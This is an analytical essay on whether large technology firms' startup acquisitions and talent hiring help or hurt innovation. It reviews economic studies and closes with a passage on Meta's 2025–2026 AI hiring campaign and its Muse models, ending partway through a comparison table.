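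Ederer and colleagues treated each of the detailed technical classes that patent offices use to sort inventions as a field. They counted the patents filed by anyone in each field before and after one of the eight firms first bought a startup with patents there. The firms made such purchases in 303 of the 1,289 classes examined in computing, electronics and related areas. In the year before the purchase, patenting in these fields was growing by about 9%, while it was shrinking by 3% in fields where none of the eight bought anything. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers paired each field the firms bought into with one of similar size and growth where they bought nothing.

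If one of the eight large firms later bought another startup in the field, patenting after the first purchase was roughly 40% higher than in the paired fields. If none did, patenting was about 14% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Patenting also did not increase after the last purchase in a field.

This does not show that repeated buying makes a field more inventive, because a growing field has more startups to buy, and that growth could cause the later purchases. Ederer and colleagues conclude that acquisitions respond to trends in innovation rather than start them. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms usually buy into a field to shut it down.

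The eight firms also seldom made acquisitions in fields new to them. In about 91% of cases, a firm making its first acquisition in a field already had patents there, though usually less than 3% of the total. Judging by their patents, the firms were adding to their own research.

### Who uses the acquired inventions?

Ederer and colleagues then looked at how often later patents cited the startups' existing ones. After an acquisition, each acquired patent received about 1.1 more citations a year than comparable patents in the same field. That is a large increase, since the average patent in these fields received only 0.8. Most of the increase came from other companies, as it was still 0.85 without the buyer's own citations. When they grouped patents on the same invention, the increase fell to 0.43.

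The timing of the increase is also uncertain. Citations to the startups' patents were already rising during the five years before the purchase if they are dated by the citing patent's application, but show no such rise in the last three years before it if they are dated by the citing patent's grant. Ederer and colleagues suggest that applicants and examiners added some citations to pending applications after hearing of the acquisition. But buyers may also have picked inventions that were already becoming important, and Ederer and colleagues accept that a sceptical reader could treat the results as purely descriptive.

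The buyer may soon lose interest in the technology it acquires. Laureen de Barsy and Axel Gautier studied patents that large technology firms had acquired, and measured each buyer's effort to develop them by how often it cited them. The effort increased after the purchase, but the increase was no longer significant after a year and a half. The decline was larger when the patent belonged to one of the buyer's core fields.

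### Why citations rise less when staff stay

Ederer and colleagues give different figures for the share of acquired employees who leave. In the abstract of the June 2025 version, they report that over 60% had left after three years, but in the introduction they report that 45% stayed, so 55% left. In the September version, they use résumés from 606 startups instead of 487. They report in the abstract that just over 50% left, and still report in the introduction that 45% stayed.

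In the September figures for individual buyers, the share of acquired staff still at the buyer after three years ranged from 44% at Microsoft to 56% at Apple. The average, weighted by each buyer's number of purchases, was 48%, so about 52% had left. After five years, about 63% had left.

Citations to a startup's patents rose less when more of its staff stayed. A patent from a startup with average retention gained about 0.9 citations a year, compared with about 0.6 for one from a startup that kept 85% of its people. In Ederer and colleagues' explanation, an engineer who leaves to join or found another company may build on her earlier invention there, and the new company's patents will then cite it. If she stays, the buyer may use her knowledge in a product without patenting anything, and outsiders have less chance to learn from her.

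A rise in citations is therefore good news for the field but not necessarily for the buyer, because some of the citations may come from competitors using knowledge the buyer paid for.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the estimated effect of retention is imprecise and the study did not check whether the new citations came from former employees. Buyers may also keep fewer people when they mainly want a startup's technology. If that technology is unusually useful, other companies would cite it more regardless of how many employees left.

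### Why acquired startups patent less

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Acquisitions and their effect on start‑up innovation*. Its economists followed startups in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared those that had been acquired with others that had not yet been. Acquired startups had been highly innovative before the deal but patented less afterwards, largely because many stopped patenting altogether. The buyers did not make up for it by patenting more. The startups' patenting fell further when the buyer was in the same industry or area.

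Alezra and Berquier (2024) similarly found that acquisition reduced patenting by 27% among the startups in their data, or by 23% after allowing for startups that closed.

These results and those of Ederer and colleagues can both be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose a startup files three patents a year in a field with 256 filings a year in total, which is about the average for the fields where the eight firms bought. A large firm buys the startup, which stops filing, while the rest of the field grows by 5%. The field's total rises to about 266. The OECD would record that the startup stopped patenting, while Ederer and colleagues would record that the field grew. The startup's old patents could gain citations at the same time.

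A startup's patents can also disappear from the data even if its work continues, because the team may file under the buyer's name after the purchase. The OECD economists allowed for this by counting the buyer's patents too, but a few extra patents are hard to detect in a large company's total. If a buyer files 2,000 a year and its new team adds five, the total rises by a quarter of one percent. Inventors who leave may also go on patenting for someone else.

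The studies also sample different buyers. Those in the OECD study come from many countries and industries, and most are not dominant technology firms. The eight firms in the other study have unusually large research budgets and a long record of buying startups. An average over all buyers may therefore be a poor guide to what Google or Microsoft does with the companies it buys, though it is probably a better guide to what happens to acquired startups in general.

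Tracking individual inventors avoids some of these problems. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) does this for acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry. Inventors who moved to another laboratory produced about two fewer patents (30%) than similar scientists. When inventors stopped inventing, the loss was about two patents each, more than 30% of their expected career output. Even those who stayed with the acquired company produced nearly one fewer. In this industry, at least, the decline was not just the result of patents being filed under a different name.

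Innovation can decline after an acquisition even if the buyer doesn't intend it. In *Slack Acquisitions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Marco Corradi, an assistant professor at the ESSEC business school, describes deals in which a buyer absorbs a startup's knowledge and then delays, underuses or badly integrates it. No department may take responsibility for the work, or more urgent projects may take priority. His examples include Microsoft's purchase of Danger and Google's purchase of Bump. Corradi wants regulators to ask whether a buyer has a credible plan to fund and develop what it acquires. This test would be demanding because even a credible plan can fail.

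A large firm may have a similar effect when it only invests in a startup. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, studied 240 corporate investors and more than 44,000 startups. After a startup received its first corporate investment, its innovation intensity fell relative to other funded startups. Corporate investors had chosen startups with large patent portfolios, so some may have slowed down even without the investment.

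### Killer acquisitions in drugs and in software

The best evidence that firms sometimes buy projects to end them comes from pharmaceuticals. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied more than 16,000 drug projects from 1989 to 2010. They found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired project if it overlapped with their own drugs or projects.

Two further results suggest buyers were protecting their profits. The pattern was stronger where the buyer faced little competition and so had more to lose from a new drug. It was weaker when the buyer's patent was close to expiry, since cheaper copies would soon take the profits anyway. This is Arrow's replacement effect again, except that the firm pays for the invention before deciding not to use it. Most of these deals were also too small to require the buyer to notify the competition authorities.

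Even in pharmaceuticals, only 5% to 7% of mergers may be killer acquisitions, according to the original estimate. That estimate is cited in *Killer Acquisitions*, a post on Truth on the Market, a blog skeptical of how well the idea fits digital markets.

There are good reasons for that doubt. A drug project has its own name, patent and sequence of clinical trials, so researchers can see when a company abandons it. The patent also stops anyone else from continuing the project. Software companies depend less on patents and more on their staff and on how well products work together. If a buyer shuts down a software product, the engineers can often leave and build something similar, and other companies may copy the idea.

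A buyer that discontinues a software product may still use its technology. In Luise Eisfeld's study of business software, buyers from the software industry discontinued the product's brand in 69% of cases, and Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft did so in 82%. Probably some of these products were abandoned and others became features of larger products. Alezra and Berquier found that 47% of startups bought by those five firms stopped operating within a year, compared with about 20% of other acquired startups. A startup might also close because the buyer wanted only its staff.

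Patents miss many changes in software, so Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler studied mobile apps instead. After one of the same five firms bought an app, developers of competing apps released fewer updates and changed fewer features. This suggests that an acquisition can discourage the buyer's competitors even when the buyer doesn't shut down the app it bought.

### How a purchase could put off investors

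In Phillips and Zhdanov's model, the prospect of a sale encourages small firms to do research because the buyer pays well for success. Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that the opposite can happen on digital platforms. Venture capitalists use "kill zone" to mean the area around a large platform where startups struggle to raise money.

The explanation begins with app designers, who have to decide whether to adapt their apps to a new platform. Suppose adapting an app costs 8 and the designer would earn an extra 3 a year from the new platform. If the platform stays independent for five years, she earns 15, so the work is worthwhile. But if she expects the leading platform to buy it after two years, she would earn only 6 before the sale. The buyer would then add the new technology to its own platform, where her existing app already works, so she does better to wait.

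If many designers wait, the new platform has few apps and attracts few ordinary users. It is then worth less as an independent business, so the leader can buy it cheaply. Investors expect the low price and don't fund the startup in the first place. The expectation of a purchase is enough to cause this, without the leader threatening anyone or breaking any rule.

The founder could avoid this problem by promising never to sell, but nobody would have much reason to believe her, because she and the buyer would still gain from a sale later.

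Zingales and colleagues tested the idea with major purchases by Google and Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar startups fell by over 40% relative to investment in software as a whole, and the number of deals fell by over 20%. When other companies were the buyers, investment in similar startups grew by more than 40%, according to Chicago Booth, where Rajan and Zingales teach.

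The drop could also have happened because some startups existed only to be sold to Google or Facebook, and lost their likely buyer when it bought another startup instead. Zingales and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the acquired companies' closest substitutes and got similar results.

But the evidence rests on only nine purchases. Large firms may also buy when a type of product is most fashionable, in which case investment would fall afterwards whoever the buyer was. Zingales and colleagues say it would be premature to base competition policy on their model and limited evidence.

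The mechanism depends on users benefiting from being on the same platform as everyone else, and on developers finding it hard or expensive to switch. These conditions fit a social network or a phone's operating system well, but they probably fit an AI model less well if customers can switch to another model without losing contact with anybody.

### Why studies of venture funding disagree

Later studies covered more acquisitions but reached conflicting results. Klaus Gugler, Florian Szücs and Ulrich Wohak found a large fall in venture funding after purchases by the five biggest technology firms. Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman found a large rise after technology acquisitions in general, and no significant difference when the buyer was one of the largest firms. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer found that venture funding rose after purchases by the five firms, but the increase soon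 faded.

Eisfeld used data on business software to estimate how startups decide whether to enter a market, then simulated what would happen if the authorities blocked acquisitions.

| Study | Purchases | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zingales and colleagues | Nine by Google and Facebook | Purchases by other software companies | Venture investment in similar startups over three years | Down over 40% |
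| Gugler, Szücs and Wohak | By the five largest firms, 1980–2020 | Startups and patent classes the purchases did not affect | Venture funding of similar startups; patents in the same class | Funding down 70%; patents up 72% |
| Jin, Leccese and Wagman | Technology acquisitions, 2014–2016 | Similar American startups that stayed independent | Venture funding in the startup's business area | Up 300% |
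| Eisfeld | Business software startups | Simulated markets with acquisitions blocked | Entry by new startups | Down by up to 16% if all are blocked; up by as much as 1.5% if only those by large software firms are |

The studies may conflict partly because some define a field more broadly than others. Suppose investors put 100 into a business area, of which 10 goes to startups very similar to the one that a large firm buys. After the purchase, these close competitors receive 3 and everyone else in the area receives 120 instead of 90. Funding for close competitors has fallen by 70%, but funding for the whole area has risen by 23%. Investors would have moved their money away from startups that compete with the buyer's new product without leaving the area.

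The results also depend on the period studied. Jin, Leccese and Wagman covered three years, while Gugler and colleagues covered four decades, with several booms and crashes. In the longer study, funding fell by 57% for purchases after 2010, compared with 76% for earlier ones. Acquisitions alone are also unlikely to explain estimates this large. If funding quadruples after a purchase, the field was probably growing quickly anyway.

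Eisfeld's simulation plausibly reconciles the two sides. Founders need somebody to sell to, so a ban on all acquisitions would reduce entry. But purchases by the largest firms also discourage some founders, so blocking only those purchases would increase entry slightly. If she is right, a large firm that buys startups doesn't stop new ones from forming, though fewer may compete with it directly.

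A larger supply of startups doesn't guarantee faster progress either. Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) modeled the American economy in *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*. In their model, a tax on startup acquisitions reduces the number of startups, but established firms innovate more and a larger share of the startups' ideas reach the market. In an earlier version of the paper, they explained that established firms have more reason to innovate when fewer startups threaten to displace them.

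In their model, banning only killer acquisitions has almost no benefit. The best policy is a tax high enough to cut acquisitions by more than half, which benefits people as much as a 0.48% increase in consumption. LSE's *New research suggests blanket bans on Big Tech acquisitions could reduce innovation* (2026) describes a different model, which also suggests that large platforms should face some limits on buying but not a complete ban. Both results depend on assumptions about how founders and established firms respond to incentives, and the studies of venture funding disagree about those responses.

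### Do license-and-hire deals discourage new startups?

A license-and-hire deal may discourage startup investors more than an ordinary acquisition does, because investors and staff can lose the chance of a large payout. Startups could then find it harder to raise money, in addition to the recruiting trouble that Fridman expects.

Suppose a fund invests 10 in each of ten startups. Nine fail, and the last would eventually return 15 times the investment, or 150. If a large firm hires that startup's team early and the investors receive 2.5 times their money, the fund gets back only 25 of the 100 it invested. A return of 2.5 times, which is the estimate for Character.AI, looks good for a single company but would not cover this fund's losses on the other nine.

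But nobody knows whether the startup would have returned 15 times its investors' money. Inflection was struggling to keep its users, and an AI startup that can't afford enough computing power may be worth nothing in two years. Investors might reasonably prefer a certain 2.5 times now. Staff whose shares are worthless after a deal might have got nothing anyway, though without the deal they would have kept their chance of a payout. Founders can do extremely well from these deals, which could encourage more people to start companies.

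The deal should therefore be compared with what would have happened without it, which could have been an ordinary acquisition, independence or failure. Ordinary acquisitions were already becoming less common before the first large AI deals. Bottan and Gautier counted 362 by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from 2015 to 2023, with a clear decline from 2020 (*Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*). If regulators or the firms' own caution had ruled out an ordinary acquisition, a license-and-hire deal may have given investors more than they would otherwise have received.

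The available data can't settle this. The payouts reported for individual deals don't show whether the deals deterred anyone from founding, funding or joining a startup. The studies of venture funding count acquisitions, nearly all from before 2022, so they leave these deals out. Researchers would also have to separate any effect from the enormous growth of interest in AI, which drew in founders and investors over the same years.

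## Can a firm use outside ideas without research of its own?

Even when startups are plentiful, a firm that relies on them has to recognise the good ones and use their ideas. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that firms learn to do this largely by doing their own research. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. On this view, doing research gives a firm new knowledge and also staff who can understand knowledge produced elsewhere.

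### How research helps a firm judge outsiders

People learn most easily when new material is related to something they already know. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They expect firms to learn in the same way.

Suppose ten startups each report a cheaper way to train AI models, and a large firm wants to hire one of the teams. Two of the methods work on large models, and the other eight work only on the small models that the startups could afford to test. A good team is worth $300 million to the firm, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs $100 million to hire. A team chosen at random would be worth $60 million on average, so the firm would lose $40 million. But if the firm's own researchers had tried similar methods, they might recognise both good teams and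 wrongly approve only two bad ones. An approved team would then be worth $150 million on average, and the firm would gain $50 million. In this example, hiring outsiders pays only if the firm already employs people who can judge them.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm needs more than one well-informed expert to use outside ideas, because the colleagues who have to apply an idea must be able to follow the expert's explanation. But if everyone in a laboratory knows the same things, they may dismiss good ideas from elsewhere, so even a firm with a strong laboratory has a reason to hire outsiders.

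A firm needs more research of its own when outside knowledge is harder to use. Apple can test Google's finished models and build products on them without knowing how to train one. It would need much more expertise to choose between two unproven training methods.

In the 1870s and 1880s, leading American companies bought most of their inventions and set up laboratories partly to evaluate them. The head of American Bell Telephone's patent department wrote in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that relying on outside inventions became harder as technology grew more complex. In the 1910s, the chemical company DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon using British patents because it lacked the scientific and technical staff to understand them.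 It solved the problem through a joint venture with Samuel Courtauld & Company, a British manufacturer with the know-how. A firm can therefore sometimes borrow the expertise it needs to use outside ideas, but only from a partner willing to share it.

### Can a firm buy absorptive capacity too?

A firm without researchers could hire some to evaluate outside ideas. Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm. Researchers need to know its products, its procedures and which colleagues can help with what, and they learn most of this on the job. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, especially those who work on products and processes. For example, a new chief scientist could judge a startup's paper on her first day but would need longer to judge whether the paper's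 method suited the firm's chips and data.

A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may never catch up, a problem Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Without experts, it may not notice that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it notices later, catching up costs more because its staff missed the earlier work. Several makers of mechanical calculators left the industry when electronics replaced their technology.

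Lockout is an extreme case, and it may be less severe in AI because researchers have published many of the basic methods and a rich firm can hire a whole team that already has the missing knowledge. But the firm still has to notice that it needs such a team and choose a good one.

### Do research and buying reinforce each other?

If absorptive capacity matters, buying knowledge should benefit a firm more when it also does research. Economists call two activities complements when each makes the other more valuable. Let Π be a firm's performance. The first number in brackets is 1 if the firm does its own research and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if it buys knowledge and 0 if it doesn't. The two activities are complements if:

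Π(1,1) − Π(0,1) ≥ Π(1,0) − Π(0,0)

The left side is what research adds for a firm that buys knowledge, and the right side is what it adds for a firm that doesn't. Rearranging gives Π(1,1) − Π(1,0) ≥ Π(0,1) − Π(0,0), so buying knowledge adds at least as much for a firm that does research as for one that doesn't.

The table gives a fictional example, with performance measured as the share of sales that comes from new products.

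| | Doesn't buy knowledge | Buys knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No research of its own | 4% | 7% |
| Research of its own | 10% | 18% |

Buying adds 8 percentage points for a firm that does research and 3 for a firm that doesn't, so buying and research are complements. If firms that did both reached only 12%, buying would add 2 points with research and 3 without. Buying and research would then partly replace each other, even though firms that did both would still perform best.

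*In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2004; published in a journal in 2006) applied this test to Belgian manufacturers, using survey data on the share of each firm's sales from new or substantially improved products introduced in the previous two years. Firms that only did research or only bought technology introduced fewer such products than firms that did both. Firms that did one also tended to do the other, and reliance on basic research seemed to make the combination more valuable.

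Cassiman and Veugelers also looked for indirect evidence. A firm that can protect its inventions, for example through secrecy, has more reason to do its own research, but they assumed that this protection gives it no direct reason to buy technology. Yet firms with better protection also bought more technology, as one would expect if doing research makes buying it more worthwhile.

They call their evidence inconclusive. Well-managed firms may do more research, use more outside ideas and sell more new products, without either activity helping the other. The share of sales from new products is also a poor measure for dominant firms, because a company with enormous sales of an older product will have a low share however inventive it is.

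### Why large American firms withdrew from science

If research and buying are complements, firms that buy more should also do more research. Since about 1980, however, large American firms have tended to buy more while doing less research. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied more than 4,000 listed companies between 1980 and 2006, using scientific papers to measure research and patents to measure development.

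Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. Papers in the most influential journals fell the most, by over 30%, while those in the least influential hardly fell. Meanwhile, the average number of patents per company roughly doubled. DuPont's papers fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its annual patents rose from about 1,600 in 1994 to nearly 3,500 in 2012, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023), a later article with the same title as the 2019 paper.

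Investors and buyers also came to value science less. Among the companies with established research, each scientific paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the 1980s, but about $295,000 in the 1990s. The value of patents didn't decline. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in 26,884 acquisitions. A target with 10% more papers, weighted by citations, sold for about 1.7% more in the earlier deals, but in the later ones papers made no clear difference to the price, while patents still did.

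Scientists at companies acquired between 1997 and 2004 also published about a third less after the deal, while there was no drop for acquisitions between 1985 and 1996. Patenting by the acquired companies' inventors did not fall. Buyers seem to have kept these people inventing but given them less time for science, or less freedom to publish it.

Arora and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall decline in papers:

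- Research may have become more expensive. But a firm's existing scientific expertise should then have become more valuable, because it would cost more to replace, and its value fell.
- Firms may have kept doing research but published less of it. In that case, one would expect the biggest fall in applied papers, which are more likely to reveal commercial secrets, and buyers should still have paid for scientific ability.
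- Research may have become less profitable for the firms that did it. Arora and colleagues find this the most likely, though they can't rule out the others.

Research became less profitable for several possible reasons. Universities and startups offered more inventions to buy or license. Many companies narrowed their business and so had fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. Investors may also have become less patient. In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, an interview published by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Arora adds that government orders supported less industrial research after the Cold War.

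Inventions did not become less scientific, as patents cited more scientific papers over time. But the increase came from companies that published their own research. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, although companies in more scientific fields would publish and cite more anyway.

Many firms nonetheless used outside ideas. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of over 6,000 American firms in which 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product had come from outside. Most of these firms were not trying to lead a technical field. Arora and Belenzon also note that corporate laboratories still flourish in AI, so the general decline in these laboratories does not describe today's AI leaders well.

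Other organisations have only partly replaced the old laboratories. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents now draw on novel science less often, and that this drop correlates with large firms' withdrawal from research. Use of science increased in fields that startups entered, mostly the life sciences and information technology. Chemicals and materials science attracted neither startups nor large firms. An AI leader that buys from startups is therefore more likely to find new software than, say, a new material for chips.

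Firms that do no research can also find less to buy. Arora argues in the Duke interview that firms without scientists can't evaluate early technology, so startups have to develop it further before anyone will buy it. That takes more time and more money, which some startups won't be able to raise.

### When competitors use a firm's research

A firm's research can also help its competitors, as Google's 2017 paper on the transformer did. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. They help the field, but they give a firm less reason to fund more research.

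Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, linked patents to about 800,000 scientific papers by employees of American companies between 1980 and 2015. They counted citations to a company's papers in its own patents as internal use of its research and citations in competitors' patents as spillovers, giving more weight to competitors that sold similar products.

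Companies published more when they had used their earlier research themselves, and less when competitors had used it. In Arora and colleagues' main estimate, a 10% increase in competitors' citations of a company's research was associated with about 1.5% fewer papers from that company. The estimate relies on differences in research tax credits, which affect how much competitors invent but not how promising a field is, but Arora and colleagues don't claim that their results are causal.

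Competitors' citations of corporate science rose by about 350% over the period, while companies' citations of their own science rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues calculate that the difference could explain up to 40% of the decline in corporate papers. This figure is probably too high, because they multiplied an estimate meant for small changes by a very large change. If the effects compound instead, the same estimates imply that spillovers would have reduced the number of papers by about 13%. Papers relative to sales fell by about 60%, so spillovers would explain roughly a fifth of the decline.

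In a study by Arora and colleagues, using competitors' science did not make a company's own science redundant. Companies filed more patents when they made more use of competitors' papers. Companies that had published more themselves also filed more patents, even when they spent the same amount on research and development.

If competitors gain too much from a firm's research, the firm can keep more of it secret, as Google DeepMind has done by delaying some papers. But secrecy makes hiring more important, because a competitor that can't read about a method has to employ someone who knows it.

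### What changes when a company goes public

Companies may also switch from doing research to buying outside ideas after an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. The IPO's effect is hard to isolate because companies often go public after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even without an IPO.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with others that applied to do so but then withdrew. The two groups could still differ, since a company might withdraw because its technology had disappointed investors. He therefore used movements in the NASDAQ stock index in the two months after each application. If two similar companies apply in the same year and the market falls soon after one of them does, that company is more likely to withdraw, for a reason that has little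 to do with what its inventors will produce over the next five years. Bernstein also checked two-month market movements at other times, when they could not affect the decision, and found no link with later innovation.

Going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions, measured by citations to its patents, by about 40% over five years, but the number of patents didn't change. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, according to a summary by Dworin, and the patents of those who stayed became less influential. The companies hired new inventors and bought other companies much more often. Within five years, acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were better than the patents the companies produced themselves after the IPO.

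Buying and hiring only partly made up for the decline in internal invention, as Bernstein explains in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*IPOs and Innovation*, 2012). The IPO could have caused both the buying and the decline, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Managers of a listed company may avoid risky research because a visible failure could cost them their jobs, and Bernstein finds some support for this. Or the money from the IPO may have let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented.

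Bernstein studied companies that had just gone public, most of them far from dominant. His results may apply more to OpenAI and Anthropic, if they go public, than to Google or Microsoft. Dworin mentions sudden wealth as one possible reason early employees leave after an IPO, and researchers at a successful AI laboratory could become very rich.

### Why buying works better for drug companies

The strongest evidence for buying comes from pharmaceuticals. Matthew Higgins and Daniel Rodriguez (2006) examined 160 pharmaceutical acquisitions between 1994 and 2001. Companies whose own research was becoming less productive were more likely to buy, and buyers' share prices rose on average. The gains were larger when the buyer already had information about the target's research. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than how many drugs the deals eventually produced.

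The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are a well-known case of organizations successfully dividing the work. Arora and Belenzon describe how University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the basic science and startups including BioNTech developed key parts of the technology. Pfizer, a large drug company, handled testing, production and distribution as BioNTech's partner, without having to buy the startup.

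Patents make such arrangements easier. A drug patent can cover a specific molecule, so a buyer keeps the exclusive right to sell it even if every scientist leaves. This matters because inventors in the drug industry often produce less after an acquisition, as Ornaghi and Cassi found. By contrast, an AI firm that hires a team usually gets a non-exclusive licence and knowledge that the team can take elsewhere.

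Clinical trials also help buyers decide when to buy and how much to pay. Each trial gives evidence of whether a drug is safe and effective. A large company can wait for good results and pay more, or buy early and make further payments as the drug passes each stage. Arora says in the Duke interview that these clear milestones suit the way investors finance biotechnology.

AI firms can test a startup's model, but the tests mainly measure what the model can do now. The firms usually want the team for its next model, which nobody can test yet. Drug trial results can stay useful for many years, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. An AI buyer therefore depends more on its own researchers' judgement than a drug buyer does. The closest equivalent to a promising drug may be a finished AI product with paying customers, since a buyer can check its sales and how many customers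 stay.

Drug companies haven't relied on buying alone, either. In the study of corporate science from 1980 to 2006, they were among the few companies that published more papers over time, though fewer in the most influential journals. Arora and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which drug companies that encouraged their scientists to take part in the wider scientific community were better at discovering drugs.

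## Did Meta's hiring campaign of 2025 restore its position in AI?

Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of whether a large platform company can recover by buying talent. Its lead in social networks gave it users, data and money, but its AI models disappointed in April 2025. Over the following months, it hired leaders and researchers from outside and cut back its older laboratory. By October 2026, its best model was close to the leaders on some tests and well behind them on others.

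### Meta's older laboratory and Llama 4

Facebook, now Meta, founded an AI laboratory called FAIR in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. FAIR's researchers published most of their work and developed PyTorch, software that much of the industry uses to build AI models. In February 2023 a FAIR team released a language model called Llama, but Meta assigned later versions to a separate product group. Most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta by 2025, and two of them had co-founded Mistral, a French competitor.

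Meta's later problems didn't come from a lack of research. LeCun doubted that language models could lead to human-level intelligence, and much of FAIR's work concerned other approaches. A firm with an excellent laboratory can therefore still have too few experts in the methods its products come to need.

Llama 4 appeared in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked near the top, but the one Meta released ranked far lower. The company Artificial Analysis runs many AI models through the same tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The two released Llama 4 models scored only 18 and 13, according to its *Muse Spark* (2026).

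### "Talent density" and the offers to researchers

Mark Zuckerberg began asking for advice soon after Llama 4 came out. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes his call with Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg recalls that the memo's first principle was that Meta didn't need many people, because "talent density is the thing that matters", and that the second was to be willing to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta invested in Scale AI and put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

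Meta then made very large offers to researchers at other laboratories, though the amounts are disputed. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles could get offers of that size. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, a package that might be worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description, and Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025.

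That same month, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI units, including at FAIR but not at TBD Lab, where many of the new recruits worked. LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company. Still, Meta kept many of its engineers and credited teams across the company when it announced its latest models. The introduction to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, therefore overstates the change by calling it a "complete talent reboot".

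Even these offers were small compared with what Meta spent on data centres and equipment. If Meta had hired fifty researchers at $100 million each, spread over four years, they would have cost $1.25 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the capital spending Meta expects in 2026, which is $130 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

Zuckerberg says that in late 2025, before they had seen the new models, he and Wang discussed spending $100 billion or $200 billion. Witman reports from the same interview that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang that the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the model failed.

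### What the new laboratory released

Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did well on questions about images but was weaker at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta presented the model as proof that its new design worked and that the company could now build larger models.

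The rise from 18 to 52 exaggerates how much Meta gained on its competitors. The Llama 4 models answered directly, whereas Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This method improves scores on many of the tests in the index, and other laboratories had already adopted it. Meta would probably have adopted it too, regardless of whom it hired.

When Meta released Muse Spark, it also ended its policy of letting anyone download its main models. Llama had been popular with developers largely because of that policy, so Meta gave up an existing advantage while trying to gain a new position in AI.

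The laboratory improved Muse Spark quickly, releasing three more versions by early September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) found that the gains came mainly from agentic work, which had been a weakness in April, and science. The best version scored 62, four points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

On September 8, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users, in the United States. It released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks and describes the models as the result of a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier.

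### How close Muse Wonder came to the leaders

Meta compared its two Muse Wonder models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A Meta model came first in seven of the fourteen comparisons, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. One of Meta's wins was on a memory test that the company had designed.

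Meta's choice of competitors also made some of its leads look larger. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta reported scores of 57.5% for Muse Wonder Full and 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, points out that Meta's documentation says this was not a controlled comparison. In the test's official ranking, Muse Wonder Full scored 53.1%, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Meta had left out of its comparison.

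The Intelligence Index is better evidence because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. The table shows Meta's scores and those of the leading model on four dates in 2026.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
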